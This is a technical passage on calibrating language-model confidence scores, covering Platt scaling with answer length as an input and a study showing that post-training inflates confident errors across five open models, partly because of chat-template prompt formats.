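Suppose the fit gives $a = 1$, $c = 1.5$ and $b = -2$. A 10-token answer with a log-likelihood of −1 gets a confidence of 0.64, and a 100-token answer with a log-likelihood of −3 gets 0.87. A curve that rises with log-likelihood alone would rank the short answer first. Adding length as an input can therefore improve the ranking as well as the scale.

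This method learns from the marked answers how much length should count, whereas subtracting a length trend from the score does not. The fit gives a lower $c$ if long answers are wrong more often, but also if the correctness function unfairly fails them, which makes the confidence biased. The formula shifts the curve for longer answers but keeps its steepness in $\ell$ the same. Fitting a separate curve for each range of lengths would let both position and steepness change, but needs more marked answers.

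*Pinocchio* (2026) uses the same form but replaces likelihood with the model's stated confidence. It takes the logarithm of the length because its responses ranged from about 10 to more than 5,000 tokens. *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) extends Platt scaling to several inputs for database queries, and *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes separate Platt curves for groups of similar examples.

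### Calibration after post-training

A curve fitted to one version of a model can also fail on the next version. Developers post-train a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training made well-calibrated token probabilities much worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

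Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect on the geometric mean. They asked five pairs of base and post-trained models about 22,000 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with a score of at least 0.95. The last column gives these as a share of all answers with such a score:

| Model | ECE, base → post-trained | Wrong at 0.95 or above | Share wrong at 0.95 or above |
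|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors grew 10- to 35-fold. The share of confident answers that were wrong grew only about 3- to 10-fold, because post-training also pushed many more correct answers above 0.95. The post-trained models were also less accurate (46% against 55% for Llama), which explains part of the rise in ECE.

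The score still separated right answers from wrong ones. With the post-trained Mistral 7B, 75% of answers scoring 0.95 or above were right, compared with 31% of those scoring lower. A new calibration curve could therefore correct much of the miscalibration by giving the high-scoring answers a confidence of about 0.75. A new curve could not fix semantic entropy, whose AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions that the post-trained models had confidently answered wrong, the models repeated the wrong answer in 68% of cases.

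They attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the network, but in their own test the prompt format also had a large effect. Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers for each speaker. Without the template, the number of confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The base models made between 18 and 92 such errors. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase over the base model for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. An engineer should therefore fit the curve to answers from the same model version and prompt format that the deployed system will use.
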